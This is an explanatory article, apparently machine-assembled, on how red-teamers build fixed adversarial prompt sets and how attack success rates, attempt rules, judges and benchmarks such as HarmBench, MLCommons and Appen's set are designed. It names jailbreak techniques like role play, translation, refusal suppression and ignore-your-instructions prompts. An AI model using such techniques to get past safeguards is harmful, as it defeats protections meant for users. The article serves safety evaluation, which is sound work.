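# Building fixed adversarial prompt sets with expert red-teamers, and deciding how many prompts a model comparison needs

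## What a fixed adversarial prompt set is

A fixed adversarial prompt set is a collection of prompts meant to draw harmful output from AI models, which a tester gives unchanged to every model in a comparison. People experienced in making models misbehave write or choose the prompts. The tester scores each model by how often it produces harmful output. Developers use these scores to check whether a new safeguard helped, and outsiders use them to argue that one company's model is safer than another's. Both uses depend on the assumption that a difference between two scores comes from the models and not from which prompts happened to be in the set. How far that assumption holds depends on who wrote the prompts, who judged the responses and how many prompts there are.

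### How models learn to refuse

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. Much of it comes from the internet and some of it is vile, so developers train the models a second time to respond acceptably. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the prevailing method. Annotators mark which responses they prefer, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. If annotators consistently prefer polite refusals over bomb-making instructions, the language model learns to refuse requests for those instructions.

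The second round of training works well against plain requests. When Zou and colleagues gave 388 plainly worded harmful requests to five commercial models of the time, the models complied with between 0% and 8% of them. The researchers then appended strings of near-gibberish found by a search program, and counted a request as a success if any of several strings worked. The rate rose from 1.8% to 86.6% for GPT-3.5, but reached only 2.1% for Claude 2. So the training makes harmful responses less likely, sometimes much less, but the model can keep the ability to produce them. A prompt that gets past the training is called a jailbreak.

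Refusal is also no longer the only behaviour that developers train for. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method it calls "safe-completion", which it presents as safer and more helpful than training on refusals. A tester therefore has to judge whether a response helps the attacker, not just search it for an apology.

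A red-teamer looks for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it produce output it should refuse. Some do this for a living. The data company Scale AI describes an on-site team that works from a detailed list of attacks and harms, follows public jailbreaks and develops its own.

### Base requests and attack techniques

Suppose a library has trained its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A user asks, "Who is the murderer in *The Harrow End Affair*?" and the chatbot declines to answer. The user then asks it to play the inspector reminiscing after the arrest, and the chatbot names the murderer in that role.

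The question about the murderer is the base request, which asks plainly for something the model should not supply. The role play is the attack technique, a way of wording or framing the request that makes the model more likely to comply. The user could have kept the base request and tried another technique, such as translating the question into Zulu or claiming to be the novelist's editor. The user could also have kept the role play and asked who forged the will.

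Researchers use different names for these two things. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, call them "seed goals" and "attack prompts". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a base harmful prompt *P* and a transformation τ that turns it into a new prompt *P*′ = τ(*P*). Their definition allows τ to leave the prompt unchanged, so a plain base request is a limiting case of an attack.

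Keeping the two separate helps when interpreting a score. If the chatbot names the murderer as soon as anyone asks, its answer under role play is no evidence that role play works. The industry consortium MLCommons builds its jailbreak test around this distinction. It first gives a text model 1,200 prompts without any attack to get a baseline. It then applies attack techniques, grades the responses by the same rubric, and reports the drop in safety, which it calls the "Resilience Gap".

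### From responses to a score

Somebody or something has to decide whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. That is the judge. It may be a person, a panel, a language model with written instructions, or a crude program that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry". The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of prompts for which the judge records a success. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, each item in the set pairs a base request *g* with a prompt *p*, and the judge *J* returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. For a model *M* and a set of *n* items:

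ASR(*M*) = [ *J*(*g*₁, *M*(*p*₁)) + … + *J*(*g*ₙ, *M*(*p*ₙ)) ] / *n*

The judge sees the base request and the response, because the question is whether the attacker got what the base request asked for. A high ASR is bad news for the model. (Some developers report the reverse, the share of attacks that the model withstood.)

Here are invented results for two library chatbots on a set of five prompts.

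| Prompt | Base request | Attack technique | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is the murderer? | Role play | success | success |
| 2 | Who is the murderer? | Translation | success | failure |
| 3 | Who is the murderer? | False authority | success | failure |
| 4 | Who forged the will? | Role play | failure | success |
| 5 | Who forged the will? | Translation | failure | failure |

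The columns show each model's score, which is 3 out of 5 (60%) for Model A and 2 out of 5 (40%) for Model B. The rows give a paired comparison. Prompts 1 and 5 had the same result for both models, while prompts 2 and 3 succeeded only against Model A and prompt 4 succeeded only against Model B. These last three are the discordant prompts, and they account for the whole gap between the scores, which is (2 − 1) / 5, or 20 percentage points.

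Quite different results on individual prompts can produce the same two scores. If the two prompts that worked against B had both also worked against A, there would be one discordant prompt. If they had been prompts 4 and 5, all five would be discordant. Publishing only "60% against 40%" leaves out this information, which matters a good deal for deciding whether the gap is real.

An attacker who wants the ending needs only one prompt to work, so a tester may prefer to score base requests, counting a request as a success if any of its prompts succeeds. By this count, Model A gave away one secret out of two (50%) and Model B gave away both (100%), which reverses their order. An ASR can therefore only be interpreted with its attempt rule, meaning how many tries each request gets and how the tries combine. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful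 requests, 100 times each and with no attack technique, to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. With a language model as judge, half of the requests produced at least one success, though some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject. The same plain requests had scored 0% in the study's main benchmark.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In the same study, prompts translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had an ASR of 96.0% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was useful.

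### Searching for failures and measuring them

Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming traditionally supplied qualitative information about where a system is weak and which attacks work, and that people increasingly use it to produce numbers. The two uses require different methods. A red-teamer searching for weaknesses follows hunches, drops whatever isn't working and pursues whatever shows promise. Finding one new kind of failure makes the search worthwhile, and nobody needs to know how many attempts failed. To calculate a score, researchers have to count the failed attempts, because they are part of the denominator. They also need a reason for including each prompt other than that it happened to work.

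Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter on evaluation, *Application*, distinguishes unstructured from structured red-teaming. Unstructured red-teaming can turn up failures that nobody expected, but the testers learn only afterwards how hard their prompts were and which harms they covered. Structured red-teaming starts from a written specification of the attack categories, the minimum number of prompts for each, the intended spread of difficulty and the scoring rules. A fixed set normally comes from structured red-teaming, though much of its raw material may come from unstructured work.

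Turning that raw material into a fixed prompt set takes work. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, discuss a well-known collection of 38,961 conversations between crowd workers and language models. The collection is a rich record of what people try, but it consists of whole conversations that nobody has filtered for repetition, vagueness or unanswerable questions, so a tester could not simply run it against a new model and get a score.

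### Why fix the prompts

The simplest reason to use a fixed prompt set is to compare models fairly. If a red-teamer spends an afternoon on Model A and another on Model B, the difference in results reflects the red-teamer's mood, luck and growing experience as well as the models' resistance. Automated attacks have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues note that these attacks produce different prompts for different models, often with unequal amounts of computing, and that small changes in set-up can change the results a lot. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack against one model under several reasonable configurations and got success rates from 71% to 85%, a gap that would look like a real difference if it appeared between two models.

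A fixed prompt set also lets the tester repeat the test on future models with little computing. The string-search attack of Zou and colleagues, which Beyer and colleagues studied, needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings. A fixed prompt needs one response and one judgement per try. Building the set takes much more computing or expert time, but this work happens only once.

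To give two models the same test, the tester has to keep the system prompt and sampling settings the same, as well as the wording of the prompts. Prompts that a red-teamer refined against Model A until they worked will still tend to make Model B look safer by comparison. Scale AI says its red-teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts in its set from scratch, without targeting any specific model.

The alternative to a fixed prompt set is an adaptive attack, which a person or program revises in response to how the model under test behaves. Adaptive attacks are closer to what a determined attacker would do, and *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that they still succeed against leading models. However, each model then faces a different test because the attack is adapted to it.

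### The public sets and what came after them

Four public sets from 2023 and 2024 shaped the field. Zou and colleagues released the oldest, AdvBench, in July 2023. It has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful instructions, which an uncensored language model generated, ten at a time, from examples the researchers had written. Souly and colleagues counted 520 prompts in the instruction set and found that 24 asked for bomb-making instructions. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) released *HarmBench* in February 2024. They wrote its 510 "behaviours" by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies; 400 are in text and 110 involve an image. Souly and colleagues released StrongREJECT the same month, with 313 "forbidden prompts", of which 70% were new and the rest came from earlier sources, including AdvBench. They checked that each prompt was distinct,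 answerable and refused by the leading models. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) released *JailbreakBench* in April 2024 with 100 harmful behaviours, of which 55% were original, 27% came from HarmBench and a related competition, and 18% came from AdvBench. They added 100 harmless requests on matching topics to catch models that do well by refusing everything.

These sets overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sets would be. They are also essentially lists of base requests. HarmBench fixes the behaviours, but the wording of the attack depends on the method a researcher tests, so two papers can both report an "ASR on HarmBench" after testing their models with entirely different prompts. JailbreakBench archives successful attack prompts but does not standardise the attacks, because its creators expect them to differ between defences. In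 a set like Scale AI's, red-teamers write the full prompt, including the attack, so the attack wording is fixed too.

Some newer prompt sets are larger and partly private, and others cover narrower subjects. The AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts per language across twelve hazard categories, with 12,000 public for practice and 12,000 private for the official test. *FORTRESS* (2025) focuses on risks to national security and public safety. Developers have also built harder sets of their own. With GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing results on its older standard set, on which recent models were close to perfect, and would instead use conversations representative of real use.

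Adaptive testing has grown alongside fixed prompt sets. The jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses attackers that probe and escalate over a whole conversation, with strategies taken from the company's internal red-teaming. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking that the research organisation FAR.AI launched in the same month, July 2026. It ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

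The older prompt sets are still in use. The UK AI Security Institute provides a ready-made version of *StrongREJECT* that anyone can run, and Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench to compare eight attacks in October 2026.

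## Deciding what the score should mean and planning the set

If a tester sends 200 prompts to a model and 30 of them succeed, the ASR is 15%. That figure accurately records what happened, but readers usually want to know how the model would fare against other prompts of the same kind and whether it is safer than its rivals. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The percentages describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the new drug is drawing a conclusion about patients outside the trial, and a doctor who calls the drug better has also decided that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost.

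What the doctor really wants to know is the survival rate among all such patients. That is the estimand, and the percentage from the trial is an estimate of it. The estimand behind an ASR is the probability that an attack succeeds, which has no definite value until somebody says what kind of attack and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues pin it down with a threat model in three parts. The success criteria, *s*, state which responses to a given request count as harmful. The goal distribution, 𝒟, is the population of base requests that the set stands for, including how common each kind is. The conditions, 𝒞, cover what the attacker knows and can do, such as whether they can practise on the model under test. With one try per request, the estimand for a model *M* and an attack technique τ is

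α = Pr[ *s*(*M*(τ(*P*)), *P*) = 1 ], for a request *P* from 𝒟 and an attack within 𝒞.

In practice nobody has 𝒟 or *s* to hand. The prompts in the set stand in for one and the judge for the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two ASRs is sound if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this test, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its own estimand well, so the prompts have to resemble the requests in 𝒟 and the judge has to agree with *s*. If the judge errs more often on one model's responses than on another's, two equally safe models will get different scores. Adding more prompts fixes neither problem. A precise definition of harm is not enough either.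 Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is exact but useless.

The same base requests can be used to measure two different things. Mazeika and colleagues applied 16 attack methods to the HarmBench behaviours, so their results measure resistance to attacks. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, sends the same behaviours without an attack and uses a different classifier as judge, so its results measure whether models refuse people who simply ask.

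### The attempt rule

The most common way to lose coherence is to change how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues gave their own attack 392 tries per request and the string-search attack of Zou and colleagues only one. Huang and colleagues' attack leaves the wording of the request unchanged and collects eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picks the most promising response for the judge to evaluate. On Llama 2 13B, this attack had an ASR of 0.89 and the string search had 0.31, and Huang and colleagues concluded that theirs was more effective.

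Suppose a request has a probability *p* of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A request that succeeds once in 100 tries will therefore almost always count as a success under the best-of-392 rule, but almost never under the one-shot rule. Much of the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 may come from the extra tries. Chouldechova and colleagues think a fairer test would have given the string search 392 tries as well, since it generates 500 strings by the time it reaches its last one.

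They also tried repeating plain requests with no attack, as Nguyen and colleagues later did with other requests. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and drew 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model, and most scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, and some of the requests were hardly harmful. The Llama 2 result also isn't evidence of how often current models would comply. But the arithmetic applies to any model whose responses vary, so anyone who reports a best-of-50 score for an attack still needs to show that it beats making the plain request 50 times.

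Using the same *K* for every model makes a comparison fair, but the result can still depend on which *K* is chosen. Suppose Model A always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while Model B has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each try. With one try, A looks worse, at 20% against 10%. With five tries, A stays at 20%, but B rises to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a test of AI agents (models that can use software tools) published in December 2026 by Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes. Arena gave 735 dangerous requests to 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and ran each request five times. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but complied at least once in five with 28.8% of requests. The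 most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of requests. If every request had had the same 44.2% chance on every run, about 95% would have succeeded at least once. The model must therefore have refused many requests every time and carried out others nearly every time.

For this reason Stanford AIMS Lab recommends reporting the distribution of success probabilities across prompts, which lets readers calculate the score for any number of tries. Averages can hide large shifts in that distribution. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings on Llama 2, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 score still rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

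The main attempt rules correspond to different attackers.

| Attempt rule | What counts as a success | Attacker it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt | That response is harmful | Someone who asks once |
| Any of *K* responses | At least one response to the same prompt is harmful | Someone who can resend a prompt freely |
| Any of several techniques | At least one technique works on the request | Someone with a collection of techniques |
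| Best single technique | The response to whichever technique has the highest ASR overall is harmful | Someone who reuses one published template |

Researchers have used "Top-1" to mean both success with any of several techniques and success with the best single technique, so the name alone doesn't show which rule was used. A tester who reports the best single technique should pick it on one group of requests and score it on another, or luck in the picking will inflate the score. Using an "any of" rule means assuming that the attacker can recognise the good response among the bad ones. That is reasonable for an insulting poem but doubtful for a chemical synthesis, where a novice may be unable to tell which of 392 recipes would work.

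Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the number of attempts allowed next to the score. It labels its results on chemical and biological weapons as the "chance of a break within one attempt". Because the attacks include both single messages and longer conversations, a reader also needs to know whether an attempt is one message or a whole conversation.

### Whether the requests are really harmful

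The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues are another example of poor measurement validity. The team wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories, based on what the big AI companies' usage policies forbid. Sent as written, the requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and attributed the high rates to some requests not being harmful, rather than to the models being very unsafe. For example, one of the requests about adult content asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

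They then checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. Many were poor tests because they asked whether the model *could* do something. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for demographic groups, Llama 3 took the question to be about marketing and replied with roughly the answer such a question invites, "yes, tell me more". Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. That finding is weak evidence, because only one of the ten requests clearly asked for a violation.

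The 1–7–2 count is a judgement, and several borderline cases depend on how broadly one reads the word "facilitate" in OpenAI's policy, so it helps to settle such questions before anyone writes attacks. The tester can record, next to each base request, the rule that a compliant response would break, the policy version, and what the response would have to include. If two colleagues can't agree on that entry, the request needs rewriting. The plain success rate also helps identify requests to check. If most models comply with a plain request, either they share a weakness or the request is harmless, and the tester has to read the request to find out which.

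### Categories, quotas and cells

Once the estimand is clear, planning the set mostly means working out what 𝒟 and 𝒞 imply for each prompt. The plan lists the harm categories and attack techniques, and usually also the harm severity, language and number of conversation turns. It then sets a quota of prompts that the writers must supply for each combination.

Quotas for harm categories directly affect the overall score. Across Arena's 15 models, according to 凤凰网, the compliance rate was 18.9% for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks. The same models would average 15.3% on a set with equal numbers of the two, 18.2% with nine fraud requests for every cyberattack request, and 12.3% with the proportions reversed. Arena picked its requests from 180,000 real conversations, so its mixture may reflect what users ask for. A tester with no such source can choose equal quotas, but should then describe the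 score as an average over categories, not as the chance that a typical harmful request succeeds. A tester can also collect many prompts in a rare but serious category to measure it precisely, then give it less weight in the overall score so that the score keeps its intended meaning.

Equal quotas don't make scores comparable across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the prompts in one category may be like a beginner's test and those in another like a graduate exam. If a model scores 10% on hate speech and 30% on fraud, the fraud prompts may have been better. Comparing two models within a category is safer because both face the same prompts.

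Severity needs a written scale, or the writers will fill the quotas with whatever is easiest to write. Few published sets include an explanation of their scale. One starting point is the list of factors MLCommons used to decide which of its results were too dangerous to publish. It includes how bad the harm would be, how many people it could affect, whether it could be reversed, and whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back.

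A plan can include other languages for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Translating an English speaker's request into Zulu to get past a model's training is an attack technique. Testing a model in French because Canadians will use it in French is part of 𝒟, so the French prompts should be what French speakers would write. Chouldechova and colleagues use the Canadian case to show that a valid comparison requires the same definition of harm in both languages, although the prompts and procedures may have to differ.

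The number of turns in a test can change how models rank. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models and found that single-turn and multi-turn tests together ranked them differently from either kind alone. A fixed set can include conversations, but the attacker's later messages must be the same whatever the model replies, which makes the attacks clumsy. Many planners therefore use only single-turn prompts, which is reasonable if they disclose it when they report the results.

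The number of cells grows quickly with each attribute a plan crosses. Suppose a plan has six harm categories, five techniques, three severity levels, two languages, and both single-turn and multi-turn prompts. Crossing everything gives 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 360 cells. Three prompts per cell would require 1,080 prompts and would still be too few to learn much about any one cell. The planner can instead cross only categories and techniques, which gives 30 cells, and ask for 12 prompts in each, or 360 in total. Each group of 12 has four prompts at each severity level, six in each language, and eight that are single-turn.

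| Dimension | Levels | Prompts per level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | 6 | 60 |
| Attack technique | 5 | 72 |
| Severity | 3 | 120 |
| Language | 2 | 180 |
| Turns | Single or multiple | 240 single, 120 multiple |

This plan supports statements about each category or each technique, but not about combinations such as severe fraud in French. The planner should accept this limit at the start.

The quotas also have to suit the people who will fill them. Stanford AIMS Lab contrasts 50 red-teamers who each spend one hour across many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single kind, for the same total of 50 hours. The large group covers more kinds of attack, while the experts produce the harder prompts needed to distinguish strong models. A plan that requires both broad coverage and very hard prompts on the same budget will probably get neither.

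### Whole scenarios or crossed requests

Writers can fill the cells by composing each prompt as a complete scenario, as the red-teamers at Scale Labs did. Alternatively, the tester can apply every technique to every request in a base list.

Crossing requests with techniques makes each technique's effect easy to see. If the same 50 requests appear plain, under role play and in translation, any difference in ASR beyond chance comes from the technique. Crossing also produces many prompts with little extra writing, since 264 requests and 11 techniques yield 2,904 prompts. But the attacks are generic. A skilled attacker chooses a pretext to suit the request, perhaps a worried parent for one and an insurance assessor for another, while a template applies the same pretext to both. Crossing also favours short, blunt requests that fit into any template, and these may be unlike what real attackers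 ask. Because the 2,904 prompts share 264 requests, they contain much less independent information than 2,904 unrelated prompts would.

Whole scenarios can each be original and as cunning as their writers, but categories and techniques are easily confounded. If the best writer on the team prefers role play and was assigned fraud, a high score for fraud could be due to the subject, the technique or the writer. A sensible compromise is to have red-teamers write each full prompt by hand, record the base request in a separate field, and each cover several categories and techniques. The tester can then also send the base request alone to get a score without the adversarial technique.

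### Plain and harmless counterparts

Harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, like those in JailbreakBench, expose a model that refuses everything. Röttger and colleagues built a well-known set of 450 prompts, described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, that pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes.

Most sets with harmless prompts send them plain. It is worth attacking them as well, as the library chatbot from earlier can show.

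| | Plain | With role play |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | "Who is the murderer?" | The inspector reminisces about the arrest |
| Harmless request | "Who wrote the novel?" | The inspector describes the weather that night |

Suppose the chatbot refuses everything in the right-hand column. The bottom right cell shows that it has learned to refuse role play in general, including a harmless description of the weather. A tester who looked only at the harmful requests would miss this and conclude that the chatbot resists role-play attacks. Whether refusing all role play is a fault depends on the product. A bank might not mind, but a company that sells interactive fiction would.

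### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark as a plan

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a plan that crosses requests with techniques. It explicitly limits the test to an attacker who sees only the model's replies, sends one text message and cannot adapt. The set has 264 base requests, 24 for each of 11 harm categories. The plan leaves out a twelfth category, specialised advice such as medical or legal help, because a response there breaks the standard only if it lacks a disclaimer, and someone who uses a jailbreak will not heed one.

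The base requests come from the public practice prompts of AILuminate. The team ran these on 12 models and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Within each category, they ranked the kept prompts by how many models had responded safely and took the top 75. Two reviewers then picked 24, preferring short, direct requests that would survive rewording. This is a good way to find requests where a jailbreak can change the response. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a random sample of harmful requests. 𝒟 is effectively the population of requests that most models refuse but a few don't.

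For techniques, they used a classification of 17 mechanisms in eight categories and implemented 12 known attacks, with at least one from each category. They tuned the attacks on about 15 separate requests and three models, choosing the settings with the highest ASR. One of those three, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, was also one of the tested models, so its score may be unfairly bad. They excluded one attack from the results because the automated judge could not handle it.

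The success criteria have two scales, each from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures how far a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation, so a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is still a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts.

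In tests of eight open-weight models, the share of violating responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. Results differed a good deal between categories.

| Harm category | Plain | Under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
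| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The plain figures rest on little data. Twenty-four requests and eight models make 192 responses per category, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three responses. The judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses when Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels, and they warn against treating the rates as precise. They grade each model relative to a reference model, which cancels only errors the judge makes equally on all models.

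The attempt rule also matters here, because the 18.65% is an average over all the attacks, as if the attacker picked one at random. Role play and templates succeeded 35.7% of the time and structured wrappers 32.8%, while encoding tricks and several other categories succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. An attacker who had read these results would start with role play, and one who could try all 11 attacks on each request would do better still.

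Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer violating responses under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the disguised request, the judge may have failed to understand the response, or the models may have refused because they recognised the jailbreak. Harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark has none yet. The team is considering a separate test for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's wording.

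The average gap in the 2025 version was 19.8 points. The models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed between the two versions, so the difference in average gap doesn't show that models have become much harder to jailbreak. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index as a plan

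*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a quite different plan, a single index that combines five tests and covered 56 models at launch. Artificial Analysis compares AI models for people choosing between them. It adapted four of the tests from public ones (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

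The choice of harms avoids much of the trouble with content validity. With Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners, Artificial Analysis listed risks in five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This rule makes it less likely that seven requests out of ten will be borderline. However, a high score doesn't measure how a model handles the harms left out, some of which are probably more common in everyday use.

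Harmful requests have harmless counterparts of the same type. The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The weighting can change which model ranks higher. For example, a cautious model might refuse 98% of harmful requests and answer 60% of harmless ones, while a relaxed model refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much, an ordinary weighted average gives the cautious model 85.3 and the relaxed one 91.7. If they count nine times as much, the cautious model gets 94.2 and the relaxed one 90.5. A buyer would benefit from looking at the two shares separately, because a hospital and a games company have reason to weight them differently.

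Artificial Analysis bases its test conditions on what a motivated attacker could do with each model. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without any safety filter, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filter out. This makes sense if the score is meant to measure how far an attacker would get. It would be a poor way to compare how well two companies had trained their models to refuse, because one model may have a filter and the other has none.

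## Recruiting red-teamers, writing prompts and selecting them

Somebody has to write the 360 prompts in a plan with 30 cells and 12 prompts per cell, and the writers' habits, favourite tricks and opinions about what counts as harm will show up in the finished set. The choice of writers therefore partly determines what the set measures. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They found that people's disciplines influenced whether they treated the work as exploration or as classification. Presumably, writers who explore will submit odd prompts that fit no cell, while those who classify will fill every cell with predictable ones. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also argue that practitioners' ideas of risk tend to leave out who the user is and what they are using the model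 for.

### How Scale AI built its 1,000 prompts

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes the prompt set behind a public ranking that the company ran in 2024 and retired in January 2025. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote the prompts. Before being hired, they went through three rounds of interviews with experienced red-teamers from the industry, which included take-home quizzes and live attempts to draw harmful output from open-source models. The company looked for creativity and for different ways of approaching a model, such as through fiction, technical tricks or emotion. It also wanted people with differing views on how models should handle politics, sex and violence. The red-teamers' backgrounds included chemistry, rhetorical theory, special education, renewable energy and photography.

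The team first practised on three commercial models that were not in the ranking: Cohere's Command R, Inflection's Pi and Character AI. They sent these models 212 prompts, none of which they kept for the set. Scale AI chose the three because they had safety guardrails and because it thought they were unlikely to have been trained on the output of a model in the ranking. If Pi had been trained on GPT-4's responses, for instance, practising on Pi would have meant practising indirectly on GPT-4.

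The red-teamers then wrote 91.5% of the prompts without a target model, and the remaining 85 or so of the thousand with one. The average prompt was 290 characters long, but the standard deviation was 418, so a few were very long. Many of the long ones set up a fictional scene. Other prompts were plain requests that an unsophisticated attacker might make, or that an ordinary user might make by accident. Prompts of 1,000 to 1,999 characters tended to work best.

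Finally, a member of the safety team who had written none of the prompts and seen none of the responses selected the prompts, removing duplicates and clearly poor ones. This person could not favour prompts that hurt a particular model because they did not know which ones did.

The red-teamers' earlier training remained a source of bias. Outside this project, they had practiced mostly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and the last two were in the ranking. Scale AI acknowledges that this could have helped or hurt those two models. The models might have been trained on the earlier attacks, or the red-teamers might have learned which attacks work on them. Red-teamers can still use that knowledge even if they don't test new prompts on those models.

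### How Appen built its 363 scenarios

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, describe a prompt set that the data company Appen built to test whether images help an attacker. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios in US English. Each scenario has a text-only version and a version that combines text with an image, for a total of 726 prompts. Both versions use the same attack technique. The writers made the images themselves or took them from approved libraries. They had a written guide that explained six techniques with examples and stated that the list was not exhaustive.

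| | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm category** | | |
| Illegal activity | 334 | 46% |
| Unethical activity | 256 | 35% |
| Disinformation | 136 | 19% |
| **Attack technique** | | |
| Role play | 254 | 35% |
| Strategic framing (claiming a good purpose) | 124 | 17% |
| Refusal suppression (forbidding the model to refuse) | 108 | 15% |
| Telling the model to ignore its instructions | 82 | 11% |
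| Response priming (showing how the answer should begin) | 78 | 11% |
| Noise or distraction | 66 | 9% |
| Other | 14 | 2% |

The writers produced nearly four times as many role-play prompts as noise prompts, and about two and a half times as many prompts on illegal activity as on disinformation. The mixture of techniques affects the overall score, as does the mixture of harm categories. A model that fails on 40% of role-play prompts and 10% of all others would score 20.5% with Appen's mixture, but 15% on a set split equally among the six techniques. Each count includes both versions of a scenario, so the 66 noise prompts come from only 33 ideas.

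The writers put harmful text next to a harmless image in 211 scenarios, hid the text inside the image in 89, and used a harmful image with harmless text in 63. Comparing "text" with "images" on this set therefore mostly means comparing a text attack with the same sort of attack plus a harmless picture. That is reasonable to test, but it provides less evidence about attacks where the picture carries the harm.

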